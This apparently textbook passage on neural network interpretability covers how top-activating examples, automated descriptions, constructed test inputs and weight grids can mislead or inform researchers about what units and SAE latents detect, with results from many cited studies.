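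Prompt optimisation can therefore find combinations of words that a given text collection lacks, and reach activations that no text in it produces. But the search may stop at a poor local maximum, so failing to find a second kind of prompt does not show that the unit responds to only one kind. The fluency term also has the same drawback as a learned image prior, since some words appear only because they make the sentence more probable. Replacing each word in turn and measuring the activation again shows which words the unit responds to in that prompt.

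## Existing inputs that activate a unit

A researcher can run a large collection of existing images or texts through the network, record the unit's activation on each one, and examine the inputs that activated it. Unlike synthesised images and prompts, these inputs cannot contain details that come from the optimiser rather than the unit, and people usually find photographs easier to interpret than synthetic images. But the researcher sees only what the collection contains, and usually only a small part of that.

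### From activations to a set of examples

Most units produce many activations on a single input. A convolutional channel has one for each position in the image, and a unit in a language model has one for each token. Researchers commonly take the largest activation as the score for the whole input, sort the inputs by score, and look at the top ten or twenty. They may crop each image to the region that can affect the unit. For text, they show a short passage with the active tokens highlighted.

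Suppose a unit is active on 10,000 out of a million images. A researcher inspects the 20 that activate it most strongly, and all of them show dog heads. These 20 are only 0.2% of the images that activate the unit, and the least typical ones. The top 500 might all show dog heads while the other 9,500 show cats, bears and fur coats. The label "dog head" would then fit every image the researcher saw but only 5% of the images that activate the unit.

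Twenty images chosen at random from the 10,000 would include about one dog head, and the researcher would probably think of fur instead. If all 20 did show dog heads, the researcher could be 95% confident that at least 86% of the 10,000 did too (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The 20 strongest images don't support this conclusion even if they all show dog heads, because they weren't chosen at random.

Random samples have the opposite weakness, since they may contain none of the strongest cases. One solution is to sort the active inputs by activation into ten equal groups, called deciles, and take a few from each. Another is to make the chance of choosing an input proportional to its activation. If the 500 dog heads have activations of 8 and the other images have activations of 1, this method draws about 30% of its examples from the dog heads. The weaker cases matter because together they contribute 9,500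 of the unit's total activation of 13,500, or about 70%.

### What weak activations contain

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, tested whether weak activations in image classifiers are just noise around a clean feature. Methods that match units with labelled objects in pictures usually consider only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. For each range, they searched for the combination of up to three concepts, such as "street or car", that best matched the places where the unit was active.

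In ResNet18, a small image classifier, the lowest range was almost pure noise. For 93% of the units, the best label for that range was generic, such as "black or blue or grey", and the researchers got the same kind of label from untrained networks. The share of units with generic labels fell to 37% in the second range and about 1% in the third. The middle ranges therefore contained information, but not always the same information as the top range. One neuron responded to streets in every range, in increasingly specific settings. Another had labels related to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

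La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of 128 neurons to be polysemantic over the full range of activations. The figure was 31% in an earlier study that used only the strongest activations. They warn that these judgements are subjective, and a neuron with five labels also has more chances to fail than a neuron with one. The labels were also approximate. Even in the highest range, the area where a unit was active and the area its label covered shared on average only 9% of their combined area. The comparison still shows that a unit can look much purer at the top of its range than it is overall.

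A ReLU turns negative values into zero, so a researcher has to record the sum before the ReLU to see them. For unit B in the earlier example, that sum is −1 at (0, 0) and −0.1 at (0.5, 0.4). B outputs zero in both cases, but the second input is much closer to activating it.

### Why active examples cannot show sensitivity

Researchers can measure specificity directly by collecting inputs that activate the unit and counting how many fit the label. If the collection contains only top examples, the count measures specificity only for strong activations.

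The same examples don't show the unit's sensitivity, which is how often it responds when the property is present, because a list of active inputs leaves out the dog heads on which the unit stays inactive. In the example above, 500 of the 10,000 active images show dog heads. With those same active images, the unit's sensitivity to dog heads would be 83% if the collection contained 600 dog heads and 1% if it contained 50,000.

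Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often SAE latents activate on new texts similar to ones that activate them. For each latent, they gave a language model 15 short texts that activated it and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. They did not ask the model to describe the latent first, because a bad description would have led to bad test texts and made the latent look insensitive.

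They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma-2-2B. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair, human raters compared them with the originals without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it.

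About 6% of seemingly good latents failed to activate on at least half of the inputs they should have. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that stopped responding when their examples were shortened, which probably left the simpler ones. They also found that sensitivity fell on average as SAEs grew wider. One known cause of missed inputs is feature absorption, in which a general latent, such as one for mathematics, stays inactive when a more specific one, such as algebra, is active. A researcher who reads only the general latent's activating examples won't see the inputs it misses.

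### Automated descriptions

Few researchers could read examples for a million latents. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the work for GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first read texts that activated a neuron, along with its activation on each token, and wrote a short description. A language model then used only the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The description's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

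According to OpenAI's summary of the project, the team described all 307,200 neurons this way. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 suggested counterexamples and revised its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

High scores were also weak evidence. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences that fitted each description, and they searched a large body of text for cases that activated the neuron. On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the sentences that fitted their descriptions, and 50% of the cases that activated them fitted the descriptions. These are estimates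 of sensitivity and specificity, although Huang and colleagues call them "precision" and "recall". One neuron described as responding to days of the week was active in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday.

The original score missed these errors because the team computed it on five texts with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong description can get a perfect score about 99.5% of the time.

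The disagreement is partly about what the descriptions were meant to cover. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI claimed only that a description scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest behaviour. But a reader who sees the description "days of the week" will naturally assume that the neuron responds to every day, including Thursday.

### How scoring has changed

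Predicting an activation for every token is expensive, so later work replaced it with simpler questions. The main variants are:

| Method | What the judge sees | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A description and a text | How active the unit is on each token |
| Detection | A description and several texts | Which texts activate the unit |
| Fuzzing | A description and texts with some tokens highlighted | Whether the highlighted tokens are the active ones |
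| Intruder detection | Five texts and no description | Which one does not activate the unit |

The choice of examples has also improved. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) gave the model that wrote the descriptions 40 examples per latent, four from each of ten activation levels. The descriptions of transcoder latents remained more accurate at weak activations than those of SAE latents. An evaluation that used only the strongest activations could not have found this difference.

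How to interpret a score depends on the mix of test texts. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses detection with 14 texts per latent: ten random ones, the two that activate the latent most, and two more chosen in proportion to activation. If the latent is inactive on all ten random texts, a judge that always answers "inactive" is right 71% of the time, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that. The random texts are also unlikely to contain near misses, such as "2001" in the example above.

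Wrong labels are still common enough to cause problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports incorrect automatic labels even among the latents that were best at classifying texts. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes two latents whose existing labels were so inaccurate that texts written from them did not activate the latents. One had a label about web development instructions but responded to the programming language Dart. Texts written from its corrected description activated it strongly. The other was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, this case shows that a label can fit every example and still be far too broad. Both cases were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such errors are.

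### Testing examples without a label

A low score may come from a bad label or from a unit with no clear meaning. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) separated these causes by leaving out the label. They showed a judge four short texts that activated a latent and one that did not, and asked for the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. All four active texts came from the same decile of the latent's activations, so the test could measure weak and strong activations separately.

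The researchers took the test themselves on 56 latents from SAEs trained on a small language model. They were right 65% of the time overall and 78% for the strongest deciles. A third of the latents scored over 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as the humans did, with a correlation of 0.85, though it tended to score them a little lower. A much smaller model was right only 27% of the time, so a latent's score also depends on the judge.

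Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five texts activated the latent but one came from a different decile of activation strength. If strength made no difference to meaning, the judge would be right 20% of the time. When four texts came from the highest decile and the intruder from the lowest, Llama 3.1 70B found it in 51% of cases. With the roles reversed, it did no better than chance. This is probably because strong examples share something specific that a weak one lacks, while weak examples vary too much for a strong one to stand out. If so, a label based on top examples would be too narrow for the rest of the range.

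Researchers have begun to use the method in domains where short descriptions are harder to write. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to a model of protein structure, with six trials in each decile that had enough examples. A latent counted as interpretable if the judge was right at least half of the time. With 24 trials, the smallest number used, a judge guessing at random would reach that score for at most one in a thousand latents. Under a weaker criterion, a result significantly better than chance at the 5% level, 61 of 141 latents counted as interpretable. The share of latents that a paper reports as interpretable therefore depends partly on its threshold.

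### One neuron and four datasets

Sampling the whole range of activations still leaves the researcher dependent on the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that this can be a serious problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. To learn whether neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, had clear meanings, they ran sentences through the model and read the ten that activated each neuron most.

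The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date. The top sentences from novels described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Each set suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings had nothing obvious in common.

To find out whether this was typical, the researchers used 624,712 sentences from four collections. Pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets of neurons' top examples but in only 14% of the random sets, so the patterns were mostly real. However, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Annotators also found patterns in 82% of cases for random directions in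 the layer, so finding a pattern for a neuron was not evidence that the network used that neuron to represent anything.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar sentences lie close together and the four collections occupy largely separate regions. The points furthest along any direction within one region are often neighbours, so they resemble one another for reasons that have little to do with the direction. In another region, the points furthest along the same direction will often resemble one another in a different way.

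Unusual sentences and the annotators' imagination also contributed to the illusion. The most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences made up 48% of all top examples from that dataset, although the illusion persisted without them. Some annotators found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others.

The remedy is to repeat the analysis on several datasets and keep only the part of the label that holds in all of them. This would have ruled out songs, dates and briefcases for neuron 221. Some directions in BERT would still have kept a label, because their meaning was consistent across datasets. The researchers checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for between 23% and 30% of pairs of words and neurons in each dataset, and for 1.9% in all four, still far more than chance would produce.

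A large mixed collection helps only if the selected examples are mixed too. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, which combines many kinds of text, and confirmed that each neuron's top examples came from at least two of them. Choosing top examples separately from each source is a stricter test, because one source can otherwise dominate the list. It is less clear how strongly the illusion affects SAE latents. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single neurons and random directions in a vector that summarises a whole sentence, whereas SAEs look for directions that are active on only a few tokens.

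### Good scores from untrained networks

A label can be accurate on every dataset without describing anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the ordinary models, on the models as they were before any training, and on versions with randomised weights. Some of these versions had all their weights randomised, while another kept the trained embeddings.

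As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so no word had a consistent representation. They chose 100 random latents from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

The scores for the random networks were often close to those for the trained ones, especially in the largest model, while the control scored near chance. Good scores therefore required words to have consistent vectors, but did not require a trained network. In one untrained model, a latent was active on the word "papers" and had a correct description. Others were active on "trainers" and "Fest". A random network scrambles a word's vector in a similar way each time, so an SAE can still find a direction for that word.

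The descriptions were not necessarily wrong. The scores measured how well someone could describe a latent, which is different from whether training had produced it. Heap and colleagues looked for a measure that would separate the two and used the entropy of a latent's activation over different tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i. A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and good descriptions. In the random models, latents mostly remained active on only one or a few tokens.

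High entropy alone is not enough, because the control had the highest entropy. But a latent that responds to many different words and still has a description that predicts its activity is hard to obtain from a random network. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs capture more in trained models than in random ones. They object to average scores that hide this difference, and recommend running the same analysis on a randomised model as a baseline. La Rosa and colleagues also used untrained networks as a baseline, to recognise labels that their method produced when there was nothing to find.

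The result may not apply to every kind of model. Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies in which scores did distinguish trained networks from random ones, one on a single-layer language model and another on chess-playing models. Language may be unusual because single words already make good features, which makes a random baseline more important for language models.

### Where a latent is active and what activates it

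Researchers can also misjudge which part of an example matters. A vision transformer divides an image into small patches and calculates a vector for each, so a latent can be active on some patches and not others. The attention layers move information between patches, so by the later layers the vector for one patch can depend on the whole image. Researchers often highlight the most active patches and assume that they contain the feature, but it may be elsewhere in the image.

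Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, examined this in CLIP. One latent, which they named "Despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor. It was responding to spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture, and was active only when both were present. Someone who looked only at that patch would have concluded that the latent detected floors or had no meaning.

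Their method, CaFE, uses attribution to find the patches responsible for a latent's activation at one place. It works back through the network, dividing the activation at each layer among the values that contributed to it, until every patch of the original image has a share. To test the result, the researchers added patches to a blank image in order of their share and measured how quickly the latent's activation returned. It returned faster than when they added the patches on which the latent had been most active. This held in every layer they tested, and attribution gave a slight improvement even for latents that were active in the right place.

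Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a latent was active and what activated it were rare in the early layers and most common in layer 22, where they affected about 14% of latents by the researchers' own judgement. Highlighted patches are therefore usually a fair guide, but they are least reliable in the layers where the most abstract features tend to be. The insertion test is also limited, because a few patches on a blank background make an unusual image that the network may not process as it would a photograph.

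The same problem can arise in text. A latent may be active on a token only because information from earlier words comes together there. Tian and colleagues had to discard many latents because they stopped activating when the examples contained only the active token and ten tokens on either side. These latents must have depended partly on text further away, which neither a human nor an automated reader would have seen in a list of short excerpts with highlighted tokens.

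### What inhibiting examples add

Parts of an input can also lower a unit's activation. For example, negative weights from units that detect beaks or feathers could keep a banana detector from responding to a duck's yellow, curved bill. The inputs that give a unit its lowest weighted sums before the ReLU seem a natural place to look for such effects.

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) found that the images that most inhibit a unit are informative in some layers but not in others. In the first layer of InceptionV1, these images look like the unit's strongest examples with the colours reversed, such as black above orange instead of orange above black. In late layers, the two sets seem unrelated. People who saw a unit's strongest examples could pick out its most inhibiting image for units in the first layer, but not in later ones.

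The images that produce a unit's most negative sums may have little to do with what its negative weights are for, partly because the ReLU discards how negative a sum is. Sums of −50 and −5 both become zero, so training does not push the network to produce −50 for one image and −5 for another.

Hamblin and colleagues suggest looking instead for images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. Let hᵢ be the activation of the i-th unit in an earlier layer, and let a be the activation of the unit under study, before its ReLU. They estimate the contribution of each earlier unit as

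cᵢ = (∂a/∂hᵢ) · hᵢ

and add up the positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose that a photograph of a duck contributes +5 through its colour and shape and −6 through its feathers. The sum is −1 and the unit stays inactive. A photograph of a blank wall might contribute +0.1 and −0.2, and the unit stays inactive again. The wall contains nothing relevant to the unit. The duck would have activated it without the negative weights, so it shows what those weights prevent.

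The images that most inhibit one of InceptionV1's curve detectors contain curves facing the opposite way. Some images strongly excite and inhibit the detector at once. These are easy to understand when they contain a curve of the preferred orientation in one place and an opposing curve in another. In some, though, both effects come from the same place, and it is much harder to see what causes each.

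Large opposing contributions can also be a side effect of superposition. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six numbers, which takes 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. When the networks had fewer neurons, changing one number produced both positive and negative contributions to the outputs for the others, although those outputs did not depend on it. The negative contributions cancelled interference between overlapping directions. In the deeper layers of InceptionV1, the same images tended to produce large contributions to many different units, as interference would cause. An image that both excites and inhibits only one unit is therefore better evidence about that unit's feature than an image that does so to many unrelated units.

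## Inputs built to test a hypothesis

Existing inputs often fit several hypotheses equally well, because the properties that would distinguish the hypotheses occur together. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah gives the example of an InceptionV1 unit whose strongest examples all show dog heads. These examples can't show whether the unit detects dog heads, snouts, or a fur texture found only on heads, because a photograph of a dog's head contains all three.

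A controlled experiment can separate them. The researcher states the hypothesised feature, builds inputs that vary only that feature, and records the activation on each. A picture of a snout without the rest of the head should activate a snout detector strongly and a head detector much less. The input (1, 0), which separated units A and B earlier, was a test of this kind.

The approach comes from neuroscience. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed cats bars of light at different angles while recording from single cells in their visual cortex. They found that some cells responded to only a narrow range of angles. Olah and colleagues credit visual neuroscience with synthetic examples and tuning curves, and compare their evidence for curve detectors with the standards of that field. The experiments are easier in a neural network, where a researcher can record every unit's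 response to thousands of inputs and repeat any input exactly.

### Tuning curves

A tuning curve plots a unit's activation against one property of the input while the others stay fixed. It shows which value activates the unit most and how quickly the activation falls on either side. For a curve detector, the property might be the angle of a drawn curve. For a dog-head detector, Olah and colleagues suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a head from different angles.

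The result can depend on the values at which the other properties stay fixed. For units A and B, varying x₁ gives these activations:

| x₁ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at any x₂ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| B, at x₂ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, at x₂ = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B, at x₂ = 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

A researcher who measured B only at x₂ = 0 would conclude that it ignores x₁. Measuring the curve at several values of x₂ avoids this mistake. For the same reason, Olah and colleagues varied the curvature and background of their drawn curves as well as the angle.

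Most properties of text, unlike years and prices, don't lie on a scale, so researchers test most hypotheses about text by comparing a few distinct versions of an input.

### Minimal pairs, near misses and variants

Two inputs that differ in only one respect form a minimal pair, a term from linguistics. If a unit is active on one and not on the other, that difference is responsible. Near misses, which test purity, resemble the inputs that a description covers but fall just outside it, so they should leave the unit inactive. Variants, which test generality, can look quite different but still fit the description, so they should activate the unit.

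*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports several cases where such inputs led to a better description. One latent, from a transcoder for the language model Qwen3-4B, had a label about English negative contractions ending in "n't". It was active on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't", so the label was too broad. Another latent, in Gemma-2-2B, had a label about keeping parallel programs synchronised, including code for "locks". It was active on such code in several programming languages but not on a sentence about someone turning the lock on a door, so it was not detecting the word "lock" itself.

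Changing one word usually changes more than one property. "Can't" and "won't" differ in meaning as well as spelling, so the pair alone doesn't show which difference matters. Adding "cannot" helps because it keeps the meaning of "can't" without the contraction.

### A worked example with legal text

Suppose that a latent's strongest examples all come from contracts and court rulings. It might detect legal text, meaning text that sets out duties or decides a case, or it might only detect legal vocabulary. The two usually occur together, but a researcher can write passages that separate them:

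| | With legal vocabulary | Without legal vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Legal text | "The lessee shall indemnify the lessor for any damage." | "If you rent this flat, you must pay for anything you break." |
| Non-legal text | "The jury is still out on the soup, but my verdict on the bread is favourable." | "I'm not sure about the soup, but I loved the bread." |

The next table shows four possible results. The activations are invented.

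| Legal text, legal words | Legal text, plain words | Non-legal text, legal words | Non-legal text, plain words | Hypothesis supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | The latent detects legal text |
| 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 | It detects legal vocabulary |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | It responds to each separately |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | It needs both together |

All four hypotheses predict an activation of 8 on the first passage, and the latent's strongest examples are all of that kind. Their predictions differ only on the two mixed passages.

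If there are several passages of each kind, the researcher can calculate the effects from each kind's average activation. In the first row, legal text raises the activation by 7 with legal words (8 − 1) and by 7 without them (7 − 0), so its average effect is 7. The average effect of vocabulary is only 1. In the third and fourth rows, each property has an average effect of 4, but the rows differ in their interaction. The interaction is how much the two properties together add beyond the sum of what each adds alone. It is 8 − 4 − 4 + 0 = 0 in the third row and 8 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 6 in the fourth.

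The fourth result could also come from a latent that detects formal writing, because the first passage is the only formal one. Adding a formal passage on another subject, such as the summary of a chemistry paper, would test this.

### Reasoning and the words that accompany it

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on real latents. Researchers had previously looked for "reasoning features" by finding latents that were more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text also contains many words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent that responds to these words would pass the same test.

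In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, researchers selected the 100 latents that best separated reasoning text from non-reasoning text. For each latent, they found the words in the reasoning text that activated it most and inserted a few of them into non-reasoning text. Depending on the combination, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents.

For the remaining latents, a language model looked for counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrased their strongest reasoning examples in ways that kept the meaning but lowered the activation. No latent met all the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

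These results show that a difference in activation between reasoning and other text is weak evidence for a reasoning feature, but not that every latent responds only to words. A latent with the third pattern in the table above would also respond to inserted words, although its activation would depend just as much on the type of text. The criteria were strict, and the language model was searching for failures, so a latent that failed on some paraphrases could still respond to most others.

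Ma and colleagues suggest why SAEs might favour such words. Suppose all reasoning passages share a cue with strength 1 along one direction. The rest of the reasoning also has size 1, but it varies between passages and is spread over 100 other directions, with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. In their model, the penalty that keeps latents sparse subtracts a fixed amount from every strength and sets any strength smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.3, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, but on average at most about 0.3% of the squared strength in the other directions remains. Because the model is idealised, it offers a possible explanation rather than evidence about how trained SAEs behave.

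### Testing written descriptions

Huang and colleagues used constructed sentences to test the 300 high-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons discussed earlier. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put each one into a sentence. The researchers checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most errors involved spelling, which they could check with a program instead.

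The sentences that did not activate a neuron were often close in meaning to ones that did. A neuron described as responding to colours was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, was active on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Huang and colleagues combined their estimates of sensitivity and specificity into a single score, the harmonic mean, which averaged 0.56. Randomly pairing descriptions with neurons gave a score of zero, so the descriptions contained some information about their neurons. But the new scores had almost no correlation with OpenAI's original scores (−0.1). This may be partly because the sample included only descriptions with original scores of at least 0.8, which left little variation.

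A description also has to be precise enough to test. More than 30% of the descriptions in OpenAI's full set contained the phrase "related to", and one referred to "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s". It is unclear whether 1995 should activate that neuron. Huang and colleagues reasonably left out ambiguous sentences, but these would often show where a unit stops responding.

### Paraphrases as variants

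Paraphrases make natural variants because they change the wording and keep the meaning. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test TopK SAEs, which keep only the k highest-scoring latents at each token and set the rest to zero. The paper measures how often a latent that is active on a text remains active on paraphrases of that text.

In SAEs trained on GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 reduced this share from 0.645 to 0.497 for rare latents (those active between 0.5% and 5% of the time). Making the dictionary four times wider had almost no effect. In a related test, latents active at least half of the time stayed active on more than 95% of paraphrases.

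The cutoff partly explains why latents become inactive on paraphrases. A paraphrase can change the scores slightly, so that a latent just above the cutoff drops below it and another takes its place. Latents closest to the cutoff became inactive in 94.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A latent that is inactive on a paraphrase may therefore still have responded to the meaning, but too weakly to stay in the top k. Recording its score before the cutoff is applied would show whether it did.

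Tian and colleagues found the opposite, that SAEs with more active latents had higher average sensitivity. The two studies used different models, different inputs and mostly different kinds of SAE, and the later result concerns only rare latents, so it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

Some latents should fail a paraphrase test. A latent that detects the word "terrestrial" should become inactive when a paraphrase replaces the word with "land-based". Failure is therefore evidence against a hypothesis only when the hypothesis is about meaning rather than wording.

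### Agents that design the tests

Building good test inputs by hand takes time, so researchers have begun to automate it with agents, which are language models that run experiments and use the results to choose the next one. MAIA, from 2024, did this for image models, and SAGE, built by Han, Xu and colleagues, does it for SAE latents. In SAGE, GPT-5 reads ten examples that strongly activate a latent and proposes four explanations. For each explanation, it writes a text that should activate the latent, measures the activation, and then accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another text.

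The researchers tested SAGE on ten latents in each of 12 layers, four in each of three language models. They compared its descriptions with those from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automated descriptions of latents. In one test, a language model wrote sentences from each description, and a sentence counted as a success if the latent's activation exceeded half of the highest activation in its examples. The average success rate across the layers was 0.59 for SAGE's descriptions and about 0.30 for Neuronpedia's. The difference was smaller in another test, where a model used the descriptions to predict activations on existing text. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.71 with SAGE's descriptions and 0.64 with Neuronpedia's.

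Narrower descriptions may explain some of the difference between these improvements. A successful sentence is easier to write from "can't" than from "negative contractions", even if the latent also responds to other contractions. The sentence test doesn't penalise a description for what it leaves out.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, include near misses in the score to correct this. Their agent, DAFI, writes prompts that should activate a latent and similar prompts that should not. If c is the share of the first group that activates the latent and r is the share of the second that leaves it inactive, the score is

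S = 2cr / (c + r)

A description that is too narrow might have c = 1 but r = 0.5, because half of the supposed near misses activate the latent. Its score is then about 0.67. On 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B, DAFI scored 91.4% and SAGE scored 78.3%.

DAFI had an advantage in this comparison because it revises its descriptions for up to ten rounds using the same kind of score and keeps the best round. The same language model writes both the descriptions and the test prompts. If it overlooks an alternative when writing a description, it will probably not write a near miss that tests for it.

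### Limits of constructed inputs

Human researchers, too, can test only the alternatives they think of. Someone who doesn't consider formal writing as a possible cause won't include a formal chemistry text in the legal experiment. Searching existing text can turn up causes that no one suspected. In their search, Huang and colleagues found that the neuron described as responding to days of the week was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

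DAFI also has a tool that needs no hypothesis. It puts every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and records which tokens activate the latent. The tool found activating tokens that were missing from the available dataset examples. For a single latent, it processed 87% fewer tokens than a search of a large text collection. However, a short template can miss latents that need a longer context to activate.

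Constructed inputs may also be unlike anything in the network's training data. Some early studies fed language models strings of words and looked for a theme in the strings that activated a neuron most. Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, warn that such strings are often ungrammatical, so a neuron may be responding to something like repetition instead of the theme. Inserting words into ordinary text, as Ma and colleagues did, carries a similar risk. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would show how much of the response comes from disrupting the text.

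Baeumel and colleagues optimised input vectors to excite single neurons in BERT, without requiring the vectors to match real words. The average activation was 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the most effective real word. The researchers concluded that interpreting a neuron by its most activating word misses most of what it can respond to. But BERT normally receives only real tokens, so a neuron's response to artificial vectors may have little to do with what it does in normal use.

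Abstract properties are also hard to vary without changing anything else. A program can rotate a curve and keep its thickness and colour the same, but no one can remove the reasoning from a passage without changing the rest of it. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that several of their tests take much more effort for high-level features. Using many passages for each condition reduces the problem, because accidental differences tend to average out. Differences that always accompany the property remain.

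One way to avoid unnatural inputs is to have a language model write the text, as Tian and colleagues did to measure sensitivity. In early trials, they also gave the model automated descriptions, but the new texts were then less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were often too general. Human raters could not distinguish most of the new texts they checked from real examples. The new texts were not simply copies, since they shared a sequence of five or more tokens with an example in 3.1% of comparisons, compared with 3.7% between two examples.

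Generated text is a good test of sensitivity, but it doesn't separate properties that occur together. A language model that is shown only contracts full of legal terms will probably write more contracts full of legal terms. To get one in plain English, the researcher has to ask for it, and so must already have considered that the feature might respond to legal vocabulary rather than to contracts.

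## Earlier features that produce the activation

The network's weights connect a unit to every earlier unit that can affect it, so reading them can reveal causes that no one thought to test. Reading the weights was easy for unit A in the worked example, where a weight of zero showed that x₂ has no effect. It is harder in a large network, where a unit may have thousands of inputs, few of the weights are zero, and the earlier units also need interpreting.

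### Grids of weights in a convolutional layer

A convolutional unit reads a small patch of positions in the previous layer. It has a separate weight for each earlier channel at each position in the patch, so its weighted sum before the ReLU is

z = b + Σ_c Σ_(i,j) w_c(i, j) · h_c(i, j)

where h_c(i, j) is the activation of channel c at row i and column j. The weights from one earlier channel form a grid that shows where its feature must appear. A feature excites the unit at positions with positive weights and inhibits it at positions with negative ones.

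Suppose that a car detector reads a patch of 3 × 3 positions and has these invented weights, which are the same across each row:

| Row of the patch | Weight from a car-window detector | Weight from a wheel detector |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | −1 | 2 |

A car window in the top row and a wheel in the bottom row add 2 + 2 = 4 to the sum. If the car is upside down, they add −1 − 1 = −2.

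In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) found this arrangement in InceptionV1's car neuron by synthesising an image for the weights at each position. A grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the earlier channel detects, so they usually put a feature visualisation of that channel next to it. They compare this to naming the variables when reverse-engineering a compiled program. A stricter test of such an interpretation is to set the weights by hand and check whether the resulting unit behaves the same way, as researchers have done for curve detectors.

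Researchers can look back through several layers by multiplying their weights together and ignoring the nonlinear functions in between. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 takes its strongest inputs from several units that distinguish black and white from colour. The multiplied weights show a simpler pattern, in which these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre.

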